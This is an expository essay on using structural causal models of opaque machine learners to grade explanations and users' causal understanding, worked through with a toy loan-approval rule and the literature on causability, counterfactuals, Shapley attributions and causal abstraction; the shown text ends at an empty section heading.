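# Building causal models of opaque machine learners to evaluate explanations

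## What a causal model of a learner is

A causal model of a machine learner is a set of variables, each with a rule for how it depends on the others, that lets a person work out what the learner would output if one of the variables had a different value. "Learner" here means a trained machine-learning system, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a large set of numbers (its weights) to data. Banks use learners to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read chest X-rays. The people who receive these outputs often get an explanation as well, and someone then has to judge whether the explanation is right and how much causal understanding it gave its reader, a quality that Holzinger and colleagues call causability. Both judgements require correct answers to questions of the form "what would the learner have done if...?", which a causal model supplies.

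Most learners are opaque, so they come without such a model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises Burrell's 2016 account, which attributes opacity to corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. A court order can end secrecy and a statistics course can reduce technical illiteracy, but scale and complexity remain even when an expert can see the code and every weight. A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. Anyone can check one of those sums, but a reader of the weights usually cannot explain, in terms that a loan officer or a radiologist would use, why a particular application was rejected or an X-ray was flagged.

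In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use the term "prediction opacity" for not knowing which real-world patterns a trained function encodes. They distinguish it from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights change during training. Even designers with full access to the training process face learning opacity. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a person can learn which features of the world a model tracks, and what each unit contributes to tracking them, and still find those features inscrutable or gerrymandered.

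### Variables, equations and interventions

The usual formal tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the equation systems of 1940s and 1950s econometrics. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) writes it as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U contains the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and V contains the endogenous variables, whose values the model accounts for. F contains one equation for each variable in V, giving its value as a function of other variables. P(U) is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, used when their exact values are unknown.

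The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill, which has three equations:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The gas connection, the knob (0 to 3), the igniter and the presence of meat are set from outside the model, and the equations determine everything else from those four values. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter on and meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

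A causal graph is a drawing of the same system, with an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. It holds less information than the equations. For example, the arrows into "flame" show that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but not that the two are multiplied.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. In the model, this means replacing the equation for that variable with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Suppose somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it so that the flame burns low, do(flame = 1). The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because the intervention affects only variables downstream of the flame. If we merely saw a low flame, it would be evidence that someone had turned the knob down.

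Every causal model, including a model of a learner, depends on background conditions that it leaves out. The grill model has no variable for oxygen, for example, so its equations hold only where there is enough oxygen. An arrow also means "direct cause" only relative to the variables the modeller included. If the modeller adds a variable between two others, a chain through the new variable may replace the original arrow.

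### The loan rule

Suppose a bank's learner has come to approve applicants who have a high income and either low debt or postcode A. Of its three inputs, I is 1 for a high income, D is 1 for high debt, and P is 1 for postcode A; each is 0 otherwise. The output Y is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and the model's single equation is Y = I × max(1 − D, P). Three binary inputs allow only eight distinct applicants.

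| Case (I, D, P) | Income | Debt | Postcode | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | low | low | other | refuse |
| 001 | low | low | A | refuse |
| 010 | low | high | other | refuse |
| 011 | low | high | A | refuse |
| 100 | high | low | other | approve |
| 101 | high | low | A | approve |
| 110 | high | high | other | refuse |
| 111 | high | high | A | approve |

Nothing about this learner is hidden, so a reader can check any claim about what causes its output against the table. An evaluator of a real learner would have its inputs and outputs but no such table.

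A common summary of a causal model is the average causal effect. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) defines it as E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y | do(x′)], the expected output when the variable is set to one value minus the expected output when it is set to another. If the eight cases of the loan rule have equal weight, the effect of high income is 0.75 − 0 = +0.75, because the learner approves three of the four combinations of debt and postcode when income is set to high and none when it is set to low. The learner approves one case in four with high debt and two in four with low debt, so the effect of high debt is 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25. It approves two in four with postcode A and one in four with the other postcode, so the effect of postcode A is 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25.

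The averages don't show that debt affects the result in only one of the four combinations of income and postcode, high income outside postcode A. They also fit more than one rule. A learner that approved anyone with a high income, and also anyone with low debt in postcode A, would have the same average effects of +0.75, −0.25 and +0.25. It would approve five applicants where the loan rule approves three, and the two learners would disagree about cases 110 and 001. Someone who had memorised the average effects could therefore still predict an applicant's result wrongly.

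### Three kinds of causal question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels: association (what does seeing X indicate about Y?), intervention (what happens to Y if I do X?) and counterfactuals (what would Y have been had X been different?). People conflate these questions in ordinary speech, but their answers can be very different.

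In a hypothetical town, everyone in postcode A has a high income, everyone elsewhere has a low one, and half the people in each area have high debt. The applicants fall into four equal groups: 101, 111, 000 and 010. Here are three questions about getting a loan without living in postcode A.

| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Of the applicants outside A, what share does the learner approve? | 0% |
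| Intervention | If someone changed the postcode on every form to one outside A, what share would the learner approve? | 25% |
| Counterfactual | Of the applicants whom the learner approved, what share would it still have approved had their postcodes been outside A? | 50% |

The 0% comes directly from the bank's records, since groups 000 and 010 both fail. Changing every form turns the four groups into 100, 110, 000 and 010, and only 100 passes. The counterfactual question concerns only the approved groups, 101 and 111. Of these, only 101 would still have passed without postcode A.

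Pearl argues that information from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one. For example, the town's records fit the loan rule, but they fit equally well a rule that approves everybody in postcode A and nobody else. Under that other rule, changing all the forms would leave no approvals. More records from the same town would not help to choose between the two rules. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data underdetermine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions.

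The difference between interventional and counterfactual questions is harder to see. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions are typically about the outcome of an action not yet taken, while counterfactual questions are about a case whose outcome is already known. A drug trial can show how many patients recover with the drug and how many without it, but not whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway.

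To answer a question about one past case, Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure in three steps:

1. Abduction: use what actually happened to infer the outside influences.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question with its supposed value.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome in the altered model, keeping the inferred influences as they were.

Applicant 111 has a high income, high debt and an address in postcode A, and the learner approved the loan. Would it have approved the same applicant with a different postcode? The form lists all the outside influences, so abduction only requires reading off their values: I = 1, D = 1, P = 1. The action is to set P to 0. Recomputing gives Y = 1 × max(1 − 1, 0) = 0, a refusal, so the postcode made the difference for this applicant.

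Abduction requires more inference when the evidence is partial. Suppose an auditor knows only that the applicant had high debt and got the loan. Only one row of the table, 111, fits both facts, so the auditor can infer the income and the postcode and proceed as before. Learners that involve chance, such as a language model that picks its words partly at random, need more care. *What is a counterfactual*, an elementary introduction on the forum LessWrong, uses a dice game to show that one can't say what would have happened without knowing whether the altered run gets the same roll or a fresh one. With a learner, that means recording the random draw and reusing it in the altered run.

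In *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) warn readers against a looser use of "counterfactual" in research on explaining machine learning. A "counterfactual explanation" is the smallest change to an input that would alter the learner's output. For the refused applicant 110, two changes tie for smallest, one to low debt and the other to postcode A. A counterfactual in the causal sense instead starts from a stated change and computes what follows.

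### A learner is open to experiment

Pearl observes that researchers cannot re-run an experiment on patients who have had a drug to see how they would have fared without it. With a learner, researchers can submit 111, change one field and submit 110. If any random draw is kept the same, they directly observe the counterfactual that a medical researcher would have to infer. But this experiment only changes an entry on a form. It doesn't show what would happen if a person actually moved house, because that depends on the world outside the learner, where the person's income and debt might change too.

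Experiments can also intervene on a learner's internal parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a neural network as a structural causal model in which "the compute graph is the causal graph". Karimi treats a deterministic network the same way, with its layers and outputs as the endogenous variables and the particular input as the outside influence. Treating a network as a causal model doesn't imply that the network has learned a causal model of the world its training data describes, and *The Hydra Effect* explicitly does not make that claim.

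*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of such an intervention on a very small network. Given the input [0, 1], the network computes two hidden values, −0.34 and 0.94, and an output of −1.2, which stands for "false". Replacing the first hidden value with 1.34, while keeping the input the same, changes the output to 0.48, which stands for "true" because it is above zero.

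Anyone who has a neural network's weights already has an exact causal model of it, but the model's variables are too low-level to make good explanations. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) concedes that it may be technically correct to say a certain neuron caused a network to detect a pedestrian, but that answer does not meet the needs of the person who asked. Karimi adds that tracking billions of low-level nodes does not scale to human comprehension. Individual inputs can be just as unhelpful. Sani and colleagues note that a single pixel may contribute very little to an image classifier's output, while a feature spread over many pixels contributes a lot. They prefer a model with variables such as "has a curved beak" or "effusion in the lung", and they accept that it will be a deliberately coarse approximation, because the classifier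 computes its output from the pixels.

The variables in the loan rule are income, debt and postcode, which are already terms that loan officers use. Anyone modelling an X-ray classifier has to find variables at a level of description that suits the people who will use them. They also have to show that the smaller model still gives the same answers as the classifier when one of those variables changes.

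## Why testing a user's understanding calls for a causal model

Suppose the bank sends a short explanation with every refusal and wants to know whether applicants understand why the learner rejected them. It has to test them rather than ask whether the explanation was clear, because people can find a wrong explanation clear. Whoever marks the test needs to know the correct answers, and Andreas Holzinger and his co-authors have argued that this requires a causal model or something that serves the same purpose.

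### Holzinger's argument

Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019), in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, introduced causability as a measure of the quality of explanations, by analogy with usability, which measures the quality of use. They define it as the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert "a specified level of causal understanding" effectively, efficiently and satisfyingly in a stated context of use. An explanation is effective if it describes the machine's statement in adequate detail, efficient if it takes minimal time and effort, and satisfying if the reader finds it satisfactory for making a decision. An explanation could meet all three conditions and still be false, so any requirement of truth has to come from the words "causal understanding".

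The argument runs as follows.

1. Causability measures a person's causal understanding, so it refers to a model that a person can grasp.
2. When a human expert explains his or her own statement, such a model already exists, because the explanation comes out of it.
3. A machine's statement comes out of the machine's model, which usually rests on correlation or similarity and not on causal mechanisms.
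4. To measure the causability of an explanation of a machine's statement, therefore, either there must be a causal model or somebody must define a mapping between the machine's model and the human's.

Holzinger and colleagues illustrate the second step with a pathologist who diagnosed alcoholic liver disease from a biopsy. Asked to explain the diagnosis, the pathologist listed the relevant findings on the slides, including fat in about 30% of the tissue, ballooned liver cells, and white blood cells gathered around them. Each finding contributes to the diagnosis with a different weight, through causal relations in a model that the expert acquired by training and experience. But Holzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that experts often cannot explain their decisions, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that a human's explanation can always be referred to a human model. They also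 consider only explanations between peers, such as physicians reporting to one another, and a refused loan applicant is not a peer of the bank's learner in any useful sense.

The 2019 wording of the fourth step, "this has to be based on a causal model", is ambiguous, because "this" could mean the explanation, the machine's statement or the measurement. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020), which also introduced the System Causability Scale questionnaire, writes m_h for the human's model and m_m for the machine's, and requires m_h to be based on a causal model. But it adds in parentheses that this is not the case for most machine-learning algorithms, which fits only m_m. The December 2019 preprint has the same sentence, so the mismatch is not a printer's error. Taken literally, the requirement would also be too easy to meet, because the paper holds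 that human scientific models are often causal. The sensible reading is that the machine's model must itself be causal, or someone must connect it to a causal model in the user's terms.

*Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* (Holzinger, 2021) compares the connection to finding similar areas on two completely different maps, and calls it necessary but not sufficient, since understanding also depends on the reader's prior knowledge and expectations. In one of the paper's examples, researchers at a cancer centre in Toronto trained a network on 840,000 tiles of tissue images and found that its features correlated with structures that pathologists recognise. A pathologist can't infer from that correlation what the network would have output if the structure had been absent. For that, the connection would have to specify which change to the network or its input counts as removing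 the structure, and the network would then have to respond as the human's model predicts. A human's model combined with a connection of that kind is already a causal model of the learner, so the two options in the fourth step are much the same.

Holzinger also suggests using decision trees, built from the features that biomedical experts use, as reference models for opaque systems. Such a tree records how experts decide, which may differ from how the system decides. If an X-ray classifier reached the right diagnosis from a hospital's stamp on the film, a user who explained the diagnosis with the tree's reasoning would have misunderstood the classifier, but a test scored against the tree would mark the explanation correct.

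Other researchers have since used the word "causability" more loosely. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) lists several definitions from earlier work, including the extent to which an explanation makes the causal relationships between inputs and predictions explicit. An evaluator could judge that by reading the explanation, whereas Holzinger's definition requires testing the person who received it.

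### What a prediction test misses

Holzinger and colleagues do not explain why an ordinary test would fail. An examiner could show users some cases, ask them to predict the learner's outputs, and compare their predictions with the actual outputs, which does not seem to require a causal model.

Suppose a user concludes that income alone decides the outcome, so the learner approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. This user predicts 7 of the loan rule's 8 outputs correctly and misses only applicant 110, who has a high income, high debt and an address outside postcode A. The hypothetical town where high incomes and postcode A always occur together has no such applicants, so the same user would predict every case there correctly.

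An examiner can instead ask whether changing one thing about an applicant would change the output. Changing only the debt or only the postcode for each of the eight applicants gives 16 cases, and the output flips in four of them.

| Applicant | Change | Output before | Output after | Answer of the "income decides" user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | debt to high | approve | refuse | no difference |
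| 110 | debt to low | refuse | approve | no difference |
| 110 | postcode to A | refuse | approve | no difference |
| 111 | postcode to other | approve | refuse | no difference |

The user is wrong in all four pairs, which are the only ones where debt or postcode matters. A user can therefore score 7 out of 8 on predictions without knowing anything about either.

Asking about changes isn't enough by itself. If asked about all 16 pairs, the user would still score 12, because "no difference" is correct for all but four. The phrasing of the question matters too. If the examiner asks what the altered applicant's output would be, instead of whether it would differ, the user gets two of the four right, since "income decides" correctly predicts approval for 100 and 111. A good examiner therefore has to know in advance which changes make a difference. These are easy to look up with eight cases, but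 for a learner with thousands of inputs the examiner needs a model of what depends on what.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper on large language models, draws a similar lesson from Pearl's levels. It adds that even interventions do not necessarily let researchers predict behaviour, and that current studies often cannot verify predictions about unseen examples. An examiner who has tried only some changes may therefore not know the correct answers for the others.

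### Counterfactual explanations and true belief

In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (2023), the philosopher Sam Baron treats a user's causal understanding as true belief about which inputs caused a learner to give one output rather than another on a particular run. A user who correctly identifies at least one cause has partial understanding, and full understanding means identifying all of them and no false ones. Baron distinguishes this from perceived understanding, the feeling that one understands, which an explanation can produce because it is familiar or offers a clear plan of action.

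Baron uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a cause. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all the other variables stay fixed. An evaluator can therefore check a belief about a learner by changing one input and leaving the rest alone.

In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) doubted whether counterfactual explanations give users causal understanding at all. These explanations describe the smallest changes that would flip an output. Baron responds that they do give causal understanding, with qualifications. Any such explanation names an input, or a group of inputs, whose change flips the output. If the evaluator treats the group as a single variable, the group satisfies Woodward's definition,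 so the explanation always contains some causal information.

An explanation may leave out some of the causes of a decision. Suppose the bank's software counts a change of postcode as larger than a change of debt. Applicant 110 is then told only "you would have got the loan with low debt", although changing the postcode alone would also have flipped the result. In Baron's more troubling example, a bank could design its measure of distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than any other change. Race would then never appear in an explanation, even where it was a cause, and an applicant who wanted to contest the decision would have no way to tell that it had been left out.

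The applicant who hears only about debt has a true belief and will answer questions about debt correctly. An examiner who used the explanation as the answer key would give that applicant full marks. The reference model must therefore come from a source other than the explanation being tested, and it must include causes that the explanation leaves out.

Baron's remedy is to give users a complete, searchable list of causes alongside the usual counterfactual explanations. The list would include inputs that matter only in combination. Applicant 010 has a low income, high debt and the wrong postcode. No single change would secure a loan, but a high income together with low debt would, so Baron calls income and debt each "part of a cause". As worded, the definition also covers inputs that have no effect. Applicant 100 would lose the loan if someone changed income and postcode together, so the postcode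 counts as part of a cause, even though changing income alone would have the same result. An evaluator who borrows the definition should add that no smaller group of those changes flips the output.

### Karimi's two theorems

Karimi makes a much larger claim, that the true structural causal model is sufficient and necessary for explanation. Karimi sorts the questions people ask of explainable AI into six kinds. Two are about the data: what explains their distribution, and what factors generate them. Two are about the learner: how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms function. The last two are about a single decision: why the learner made it, and why the decision would have differed for a different input. For Karimi, an answer is accurate and complete only if it exactly matches the true causal model's prediction.

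According to the sufficiency theorem, someone with full access to the true model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided that the model has no loops, no unmeasured common causes and well-defined outside influences. This is hard to dispute because the true model's answers are correct by definition, so the proof only has to show that the model yields an answer to each question. Karimi denies that this makes the result a tautology and compares the true model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor for a given problem. Researchers rarely have access to that classifier, but it sets the limit that real predictors approach.

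According to the necessity theorem, any model that differs from the true one in even one equation, or in the distribution of its outside influences, must get at least one of the six questions wrong. The proof assumes that the six questions form a "separating family", meaning that for any two different models in the class under consideration, at least one question has different answers. This assumption already contains most of what the theorem was meant to establish, because it implies that any rival model disagrees with the true one on some question, and the true model is right by definition.

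Karimi offers some support for it. In the proof sketch, a different model "may" imply a different distribution of data and "can" give different results under intervention, which is weaker than "must". According to an appendix, even models that fit the same observations will differ in the direction of some arrow, and therefore in the result of some intervention. But two models can have all the same arrows but different equations. Suppose the bank's learner tosses a fair virtual coin for every applicant like 110 and approves on heads, while a rival model has it approving on tails. Both models give the same answers about how many of these applicants get a loan, what happens if someone changes their postcodes, and how a particular applicant would have fared with low debt and the same toss. Only a question about which face the coin showed would distinguish the models. Karimi's question about underlying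 factors might be broad enough to include the coin, but then it amounts to asking for the model itself, which makes the theorem trivial.

A reference model only has to be right on the questions the examiner asks. The model "approve if income is high and the postcode is A" is wrong about the loan rule as a whole, but it agrees with the rule on all four applicants with high debt, so it will correctly mark answers to any question about changing their incomes or postcodes. It can fail when a question lowers somebody's debt, because it refuses applicant 100, whom the loan rule approves.

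Karimi concedes much of this, describing the theorems as a "normative ideal" and recommending partial models that are "good enough" for the queries of interest. Karimi also allows that correlations may be enough when the aim is only to detect patterns or anomalies. Building even a partial model is demanding, because the evaluator cannot rely on a good fit to the recorded cases. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) warns that two causal models can both fit the data yet produce opposite explanations of the same learner, each claimed as certain.

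### Objections to needing a model

An examiner who can run the learner may not need to build a causal model first, because they can submit an altered form and read off the answer. Baron's test works this way and requires only a choice of variables. This approach is enough when the learner has a few named inputs and the list of test questions is short. The examiner can then run every altered case in advance and mark the user's answers against the results, and the list of results serves as a small causal model.

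Querying the learner directly is not enough, for two reasons. First, there can be too many cases to test. Twenty yes-or-no inputs already make 1,048,576 possible applicants, and Baron acknowledges that a complete search for causes has yet to be shown to be computationally viable. An examiner who infers the untested answers from the tested ones is relying on a model, even if nobody has written it down. Second, users often think in terms of things that are not inputs. An X-ray classifier has no field for "fluid in the lung" that an examiner could switch off, and a clumsy edit to the image may change other things as well. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) takes the features that influence a learner's prediction as the ground truth for explanations, even when the learner relies on spurious correlations. It describes this ground truth as challenging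 to obtain for real-world datasets, and uses synthetic settings where researchers can intervene without introducing artefacts.

Karimi reports another objection, that people reason with intuitive theories, such as theories about objects and forces in physics, and not with graphs of variables. They ask things like "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?", which is difficult to express as setting a variable to a value. Karimi replies that researchers can extend causal models with higher-level layers closer to human thinking, though this work remains unfinished. For grading, a simpler reply is that the examiner compares answers, and a user can reach the right answer through a graph, a story or a mental picture. The objection then applies only to questions that the reference model cannot express, which the examiner will have to leave out or mark by other means.

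In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) regard explanations as statistics of complicated functions, which people should interpret with the same care as traditional statistical quantities. On this view, a user might understand an explanation by knowing what its numbers measure. That knowledge is reasonable to test, but a user could know exactly what an average effect of +0.25 for postcode A means without knowing whether the postcode mattered to applicant 100.

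Finally, one might judge understanding by task performance, such as whether loan officers make better decisions with the explanation than without it. The evidence suggests that this measures something other than causal understanding. Chou and colleagues describe studies in which causal information improved the decisions of people who had no prior knowledge or beliefs about the task, but not those of people who already knew the domain. An expert whose score doesn't change may have learned nothing about the learner, or may have learned a lot that the task didn't require. A bank that only wants fewer bad loans can measure that without a reference model. If it also wants to know whether its officers would recognise a refusal that depended on the applicant's postcode, it has to ask them about the postcode and know which refusals depended on it.

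## Choosing which system to model, and at what level

Before the bank can mark answers to its questions, it has to decide which system the questions are about. Applicant 010 has a low income, high debt and an address outside postcode A, and asks, "What if my income were high?" One evaluator changes only the income field and resubmits the form, which now reads 110, and the learner refuses. Another evaluator knows that this applicant would use a higher income to pay off the debt, so the form would read 100 and the learner would approve. Both answers are right, because the first comes from a model of the learner alone and the second from a model that also includes the part of the world that supplies the learner's inputs.

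The larger model needs one more equation. Let B be 1 for a person who has borrowed heavily, and let D = B × (1 − I), so that debt stays high only while income is low. Pearl's three steps then work as before. Applicant 010 has high debt, so B must be 1. Setting I to 1 gives D = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the loan rule gives Y = 1 × max(1 − 0, 0) = 1. In the model of the learner alone, no arrow runs from income to debt, so the same change leaves D at 1 and Y is 0.

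An examiner who overlooks the difference between changing only the income field on a loan form and changing the applicant's actual income can mark a good answer wrong. An applicant who answers "approved" may know the loan rule perfectly but be thinking about how a pay rise would affect their debts. Asking about "a form identical to yours except for the income field" removes the ambiguity.

Karimi separates the learner from the causal model of the world, and sorts everyday questions by what they are about. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, a question about feature weights is about the learner, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a single decision. Applicant 010 asked nearly the same question as the last one, but classifying it as a question about a decision doesn't settle whether the evaluator should let the debt change. Karimi's two theorems have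 a similar gap, because they evaluate all six kinds of question against one true model of "the data-generating process". That model can be used to answer questions about a learner's internal parts only if the process includes the learner.

### Five possible targets

An evaluator could build a causal model of any of these:

- The function from inputs to outputs. Would the learner approve this form if the postcode field were different?
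- The path from concepts through the input to the output. Would the classifier still flag this X-ray if the patient had no fluid in the lung?
- The internal computation. Does some part of the network keep track of debt, and does the output depend on that part?
- The training process. Would the learner still use the postcode if the bank had trained it on records from another town?
- The world that the data describe. Would this person's debt fall if their income rose?

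A question about fluid in the lung requires a model that includes part of the world outside the classifier, because the classifier's input is an image rather than the fluid itself. The evaluator has to specify how the image would change if the fluid were absent before the classifier can process the new image.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al., 2026) lists four things researchers can change in a language model: the prompt, the activations (the numbers its layers pass on), features computed from those activations, and the weights. All four belong to the learner or its input. Even with full access to the bank's system, an evaluator can't find out by running it whether people pay off their debts when they earn more.

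### Intervening on inputs or conditioning on them

The same confusion appears in a dispute about feature attributions, explanations that score each input for its share in an output. Many use Shapley values, a game theory formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The method reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change in the expected output when its value is revealed. At each step it needs values for the inputs still missing. It can condition, drawing them from applicants who share the values revealed so far, or intervene, fixing the revealed values and drawing the rest from the whole population.

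The choice can decide whether an input gets any credit. Suppose a learner approves everyone with a high income and ignores the other two fields. In the hypothetical town where high incomes and postcode A always go together, it approves half of all applicants. For applicant 101, conditioning on postcode A raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because everyone in postcode A has a high income. Whichever of income and postcode comes first therefore gets all the credit, and on average each scores 0.25. Under intervention, fixing the postcode at A while drawing incomes from the whole town leaves the expected output at 0.5, so the postcode scores 0 and income scores 0.5.

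Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, argued for intervening on an algorithm's inputs because these are the values someone enters, not the real-world quantities they stand for, so changing one field leaves the others unchanged. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the learner or relationships in the data. Heskes and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, also intervene, but on the features as they occur in the world, so changing one feature also changes the features it causes. For applicant 010, their approach would include the reduction in debt that a higher income causes.

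Intervening tests the learner on forms that never occur, such as 100 in this town, and that the training records don't cover. Its outputs on those forms are still facts about the learner, but a user might reasonably not care about them. Conditioning is also useful. A regulator may want to know that the income-only learner approves everybody in postcode A and nobody elsewhere, and the postcode's score of 0.25 is a sign of that pattern. But the score does not mean that the learner uses the postcode. If the bank used it as an answer key, it would mark as correct an applicant's mistaken belief that writing a different postcode on the form would help.

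For questions about the learner, then, the answer key should come from interventions on its inputs. Joshi and colleagues also warn that the results of SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley scores, depend on a baseline the analyst chooses. An evaluator who uses such scores has to report the baseline with them.

### How coarse the model can be

After choosing a target, the evaluator has to choose variables. The loan rule has three, but a smaller model could merge debt and postcode into one variable, S, which is 1 if debt is low or the postcode is A, and 0 otherwise. The rule then becomes Y = I × S.

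*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) brings many existing definitions of a sound summary under one formal scheme. Its central requirement is a consistency condition, which uses a map from the values of the fine variables to the values of the coarse ones. Changing something in the fine model and then translating the result into coarse terms must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the coarse model.

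The merged model passes. In the fine model, lowering applicant 110's debt gives 100, which is approved. In the coarse model, the same applicant starts with I = 1 and S = 0, and the change sets S to 1, which also gives an approval. S equals 1 when the applicant has low debt, postcode A, or both, and with a high income all three cases lead to approval.

Merging income and debt into one variable does not work. Let F, for "sound finances", be 1 if income is high and debt is low, and 0 otherwise. Within postcode A, F is 0 for applicants 001, 011 and 111. The learner refuses 001 and 011 but approves 111. The question "What happens in postcode A if finances are unsound?" therefore has no single answer, because the decision depends on which combination of income and debt makes them unsound. To an evaluator who fitted a model with F to the data, approvals would look partly random, even though the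 learner is deterministic.

Two earlier papers set out the main definitions. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, required a coarse model to give the right distribution of outcomes under a chosen set of interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that a convenient distribution of outside influences could hide real differences between the models. Suppose nobody in a town combines a high income with high debt. The rule "approve if finances are sound" would then match the learner for every applicant there, even after someone changed all the postcodes, but it would fail if an applicant like 111 moved in. Beckers and Halpern therefore proposed stricter definitions that require the match to hold whatever the outside influences are. The strictest of these also allow every intervention on the coarse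 variables.

According to Lorenz and Tull, researchers have not agreed on which definition suits which situation. A reference model only has to be right on the questions asked, so a coarse one used for grading has to be consistent under every change the examiner will ask about. Evaluators of learners have an exact fine model in the network's weights, whereas the fine model of the weather or the brain is itself a guess. Evaluators can therefore test the coarse model by making matching interventions in both models and formally comparing the results.

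A coarse model can be sound and still leave out something people need to know. The model Y = I × S never gives a wrong answer, but it can't be used to tell whether the postcode made the difference for applicant 111. If the bank's explanation mentioned only "the second test", applicants could understand it fully without learning that the test involves their address. Adding debt as a separate variable beside S would not help, because the two can't be set independently. S is 1 whenever debt is low, so no intervention can set debt to low and S to 0. Lorenz and Tull mention causal studies of racial discrimination as an area where mixing levels in this way causes trouble.

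Karimi holds that no single set of variables is correct for every purpose, and that the level of detail should suit the person receiving the explanation. That is sensible advice for writing explanations, but someone evaluating them needs a reference model at least as detailed as the most detailed question they will ask. For the bank, that means keeping postcode as a separate variable, even if its letters to applicants never mention it.

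### Stating what the evidence can settle

Joshi and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about how a learner works should specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of changes the investigator may make. The equivalence class is the set of rival hypotheses that the available evidence does not distinguish. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in that set.

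Suppose an auditor of the loan rule has only the records from the hypothetical town, which cover applicants 101 and 111 (approved) and 000 and 010 (refused). A rule for three yes-or-no inputs must give an output for eight cases. The records fix four of these, and each of the other four could go either way, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the records. The auditor wants to know whether the postcode made the difference for applicant 111, but the 16 rules give different answers.

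Now the bank lets the auditor submit one altered form. The auditor sends 110 and gets a refusal, which leaves eight rules. All eight approve 111 and refuse 110, so this one query settles the question about this applicant, even though the auditor still doesn't know what the learner does with 100, 001 or 011. The average effect of the postcode over all eight cases could still be +0.25, +0.5, +0.75 or +1, and finding it would take three more queries.

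Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. The filings look, feel and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, an auditor who has only the town's records cannot separate income from postcode, because those records never show one without the other.

A claim can go wrong in two ways. The evidence may come from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy than the claim, as when someone concludes from the town's records that the learner uses the postcode. Or the evidence may be of the right kind but fail to rule out rival explanations. For example, suppose researchers alter one part of a language model and it then refuses fewer requests. They have shown that this part can change refusals, but not that it is the only part that can, or that altering it will have the same effect on new prompts.

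Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often researchers overstate their evidence, using 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models. In the initial grading, done by a language model with human oversight, about 53% of the claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. When seven language models regraded the claims under fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, so the pilot shows little more than that such wording is common. The grading guide treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the team's checklist for researchers classes "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Since even Joshi and colleagues classify this common verb in two ways, examiners should avoid such verbs and ask what would happen after a stated change.

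Some researchers see less need for all this. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues would judge work on a model's internals by whether it succeeds at well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. One such explanation is that income alone decides, which passes every prediction test in the town but fails on applicant 110.

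### Learners with random outputs

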